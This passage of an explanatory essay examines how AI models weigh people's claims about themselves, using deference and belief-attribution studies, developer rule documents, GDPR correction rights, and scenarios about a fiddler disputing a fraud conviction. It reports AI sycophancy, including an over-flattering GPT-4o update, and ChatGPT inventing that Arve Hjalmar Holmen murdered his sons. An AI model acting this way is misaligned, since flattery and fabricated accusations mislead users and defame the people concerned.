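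Training a model to resist users isn't a complete remedy. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct:

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5's apparent independence extended to correct suggestions, and it rejected 46% of them even if every suggestion it adopted from credible sources was correct. Shapira and colleagues also found that telling models not to defer to the user made them less responsive to credible sources. An assistant that simply stands its ground would be hard for a guilty man to manipulate, but it might also reject a correction from an innocent man with a court certificate.

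Credentials also affect models' answers in another way. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes/no questions and showed them answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. They made these answers right half the time for every kind of source. In one experiment, up to nine sources of the same kind agreed. In another, one human and one language model disagreed, and the researchers recorded which one a model followed if it changed its original answer.

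| Type of question | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong language models | Changed answer to match an expert, not a language model | Changed answer to match a friend, not a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% | 91% | 40% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% | 95% | 38% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 39% | 81% | 28% |

The figures for wrong sources overstate the sources' influence, because the models would have given some of those wrong answers anyway. On reading comprehension, the models were wrong about 11% of the time with no advice. In the second experiment, they also changed their answers on only 4% to 13% of questions.

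The person concerned is neither a "friend" nor an "expert". A fiddler has no credentials in criminal records, so a model that favours experts might treat him like a friend and prefer another AI system's claim about him to his own. Researchers could test this by adding "the person the question is about" to the list of sources.

### When a model disputes what the user believes

Models sometimes override what users say they believe, even though people have first-person authority about their own beliefs. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models with 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief. In the Stanford interview *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead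 of answering.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released from May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that", accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs. So the models could usually separate a belief from a fact, but were much worse at it when the belief was the user's.

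A follow-up suggests that the models were judging whether a statement was true instead of whether the person believed it. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten freely downloadable models statements such as "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when X was false than when it was true. The gap grew to 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember".

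In their written reasoning, the models often checked whether X was true, and when they did this for a false X, they usually got the answer wrong. Accuracy on false claims averaged 48.3% across "believe" and three similar phrases. Telling the models not to fact-check raised it to 80.7%, and requiring a fact-check lowered it to 37.2%.

Saying that someone remembers a robbery usually implies that the robbery happened, so answering "no" is partly defensible if it didn't. The result for "remember" is therefore less serious than the result for "believe", which carries no such implication.

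Nguyen and Salim warn that telling an assistant not to fact-check could also suppress corrections that users need. But an assistant can acknowledge a user's belief and dispute the fact in the same answer, for example by writing, "You believe the court acquitted you, but the judgment I found records a conviction." The user can then see that the assistant has understood him, and he knows what he would have to disprove.

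### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors an assistant might make, and says that expressing uncertainty can reduce the harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also discusses rules about avoiding sycophancy and protecting people's privacy. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to questions such as "Why did Alan Rourke commit fraud?", where the user assumes the accusation is true.

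Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to acknowledge "its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant" and to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It counts deliberately vague answers meant to placate someone as a breach of honesty, so Claude shouldn't drop a well-supported claim just because the user is upset. It also prohibits technically true statements that mislead, which would rule out "the fiddler has not commented" if nobody had asked him.

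OpenAI and Anthropic agree on most of this. OpenAI specifically names damaging errors about a person as a risk. Anthropic has a broader principle that serving users shouldn't come at the expense of others, and compares Claude to a contractor who won't break safety codes for a client. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without being asked, so volunteering that someone has a conviction needs more justification than answering a question about it. OpenAI has a separate rule on privacy, while Anthropic treats privacy as one of several values to weigh when a request could cause harm.

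These rules don't settle how much a denial should count as evidence, and one of them could lead an assistant to mishandle a dispute like the fiddler's. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance that the assistant should acknowledge the feelings of users who show signs of delusion or mania without reinforcing their ungrounded beliefs. That is sensible for someone who thinks a chatbot has chosen him as a prophet. But if an assistant mistakes a falsely accused man for such a user, it will offer him sympathy instead of correcting the accusation.

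Models also don't always follow the rules. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's rules prohibited this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target for future behaviour.

### Correction rights and the Holmen complaint

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people dispute a claim outside any conversation. Article 16 lets a person require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them. The organisation can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts, and it normally has a month to respond. Article 18 lets the person limit how the organisation uses the disputed data while it checks their accuracy. If the organisation refuses the correction, it must explain why, and the person can complain to a regulator or go to court.

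This procedure deals with impersonation and the motive to deny a true claim, and it doesn't assume that the person is right. It gives an innocent man some protection while he waits, and although a guilty man could use Article 18 to delay the use of accurate data, he couldn't get a permanent correction without evidence.

The procedure is harder to apply to a language model, as Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case shows. Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The invented story got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, so someone who knew him slightly might have found it more believable.

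In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on Holmen's behalf to the data protection authority in Norway, which isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR. Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. By then, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

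A language model has no entry for Holmen's supposed crime that OpenAI could correct. In an earlier dispute about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person too. Such a block might be a relief to a private citizen, but it would be a poor remedy for a fiddler who depends on people finding his concerts. It would also affect anyone who shares his name.

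A developer could instead keep a list of verified corrections and have the assistant check it before writing about someone. The model would still contain the false pattern, but the correction would reach the next organiser, who wouldn't see it if the assistant only conceded the error in the fiddler's own chat.

### Philip Roth and Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with such disputes for years. Their policy on living people requires them to remove contentious claims without waiting for a discussion if the claims lack a good source. If reliable sources report an allegation against a public figure who has denied it, the article should include the denial. The subject can ask for changes, but editors don't have to make them.

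In September 2012, the novelist Philip Roth objected in an open letter on The New Yorker's website that Wikipedia wouldn't accept his word about his own novel. Wikipedia's article on *The Human Stain*, which is about a professor who hides his Black ancestry, linked the story to the life of the critic Anatole Broyard. Roth wrote that it came from something that happened to his friend Melvin Tumin, a Princeton sociologist. Tumin had asked whether two absent students were "spooks", meaning ghosts, and was accused of racism because both students were Black. When someone acting for Roth tried to remove the claim about Broyard, a Wikipedia administrator replied that Roth wasn't a credible source and that the site required secondary ones.

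The administrator had a reason for this, since Wikipedia often can't tell who is behind an account and its readers can't check a private message. The open letter solved both problems, because The New Yorker vouched for its author and anyone could cite it. Editors then added Roth's explanation to the article. They could still report that some reviewers had seen Broyard in the character, since Roth had no special authority over what reviewers thought.

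Roth's authority was limited even on the novel's origins. He knew best what he had in mind as he wrote, but a claim about what inspired a book is partly a claim about causes, and the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's research were wrong about what had caused their choices. Roth could have sincerely traced the plot to Tumin even if what he had heard about Broyard also influenced it. An assistant asked about the novel should present both Roth's account and the reviewers' comparison, and attribute each to its source.

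Most people can't get a letter published in The New Yorker, but Wikipedia allows people's own websites as sources for some facts about themselves, provided that the material is clearly authentic and not unduly self-serving. An assistant could treat a fiddler's website the same way, accepting it as a source for his home town and quoting his denial of fraud with attribution.

### A user explains their own essay

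Suppose a student asks an assistant to summarise her essay on exams. The assistant writes that she wants schools to test five-year-olds every week, and she replies that the passage is satire. The assistant should accept this and treat the passage as satire from then on. It has no better evidence of what she meant, and little harm follows if someone else wrote the essay.

The assistant can still tell her that the passage doesn't read as satire. She is the authority on what she meant, but not on how readers will take it, and she may be a worse judge of that than a stranger because she already knows the joke. If she says the essay never mentions five-year-olds, the assistant can quote the sentence that does.

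The situation changes if her school has objected to the essay and she asks the assistant to confirm that she was joking. She then has a motive to reinterpret the passage, and she may have come to believe that it was a joke. The assistant can help her explain what she meant and point to any exaggeration in the text that supports her account, but it shouldn't claim to know what she was thinking when she wrote it.

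### A user denies a documented conviction

Suppose a user says he is Alan Rourke and has no convictions, but the assistant has found a court judgment against an Alan Rourke. The assistant should first check whether the judgment is about him. It can tell him the town and age in the judgment and let him compare them with his own, so he doesn't have to share private details. If he says they don't match, the assistant should stop connecting the judgment to him in that conversation. It still can't assure anyone else that he isn't the man in the judgment.

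If the details do match, the assistant should find out whether he denies the conviction or only the crime, since someone who says "I didn't do it" may accept that he was convicted. Many sub-postmasters were convicted of thefts that never happened, and in 2024 the British Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of those convictions. A judgment from 2014 can therefore be authentic, wrong about what happened and no longer in force. The assistant should check for an appeal or a pardon before repeating that he was convicted.

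If the assistant finds neither, it could write, "The judgment records a fraud conviction for someone with your name, age and home town. I found no successful appeal, but I may have missed one, and the court can confirm its records." Apologizing and stating that he has no convictions would be worse, even in a private chat, because he could show an employer a screenshot.

The assistant doesn't need to win the argument. If the person next asks for help choosing tunes for a concert, it can drop the subject. If he asks for a letter telling a charity that he has no convictions, it should explain why it can't state that as a fact.

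### An organiser asks about someone who has denied the claim

Finally, suppose an organiser asks whether the Halifax fiddler has a fraud conviction, and the fiddler has denied it on his website. He isn't in the conversation to object, so the assistant should look for his account as well as reports about the crime. A search for "Alan Rourke fraud" could easily return the newspaper report but not his website.

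If the court report is clearly about the man from Corner Brook, the assistant should say that someone else was convicted. Writing only that the fiddler "denies" fraud would make a settled question sound open, as "Holmen denies murdering his sons" would. If a court record clearly identifies the fiddler, the assistant should report the conviction and then his denial, without suggesting that the two are equally good evidence.

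If the assistant can't tell which man the report describes, it could write, "I found a report of a fraud conviction for an Alan Rourke from Corner Brook. The Halifax fiddler says on his website that he has no convictions, and I can't confirm whether they are the same person." The denial is weak evidence, but it shows the organiser that the fiddler is willing to discuss the matter. The assistant should also link to the fiddler's contact page, because an organiser may be more willing to ask an awkward question if the email address is easy to find.
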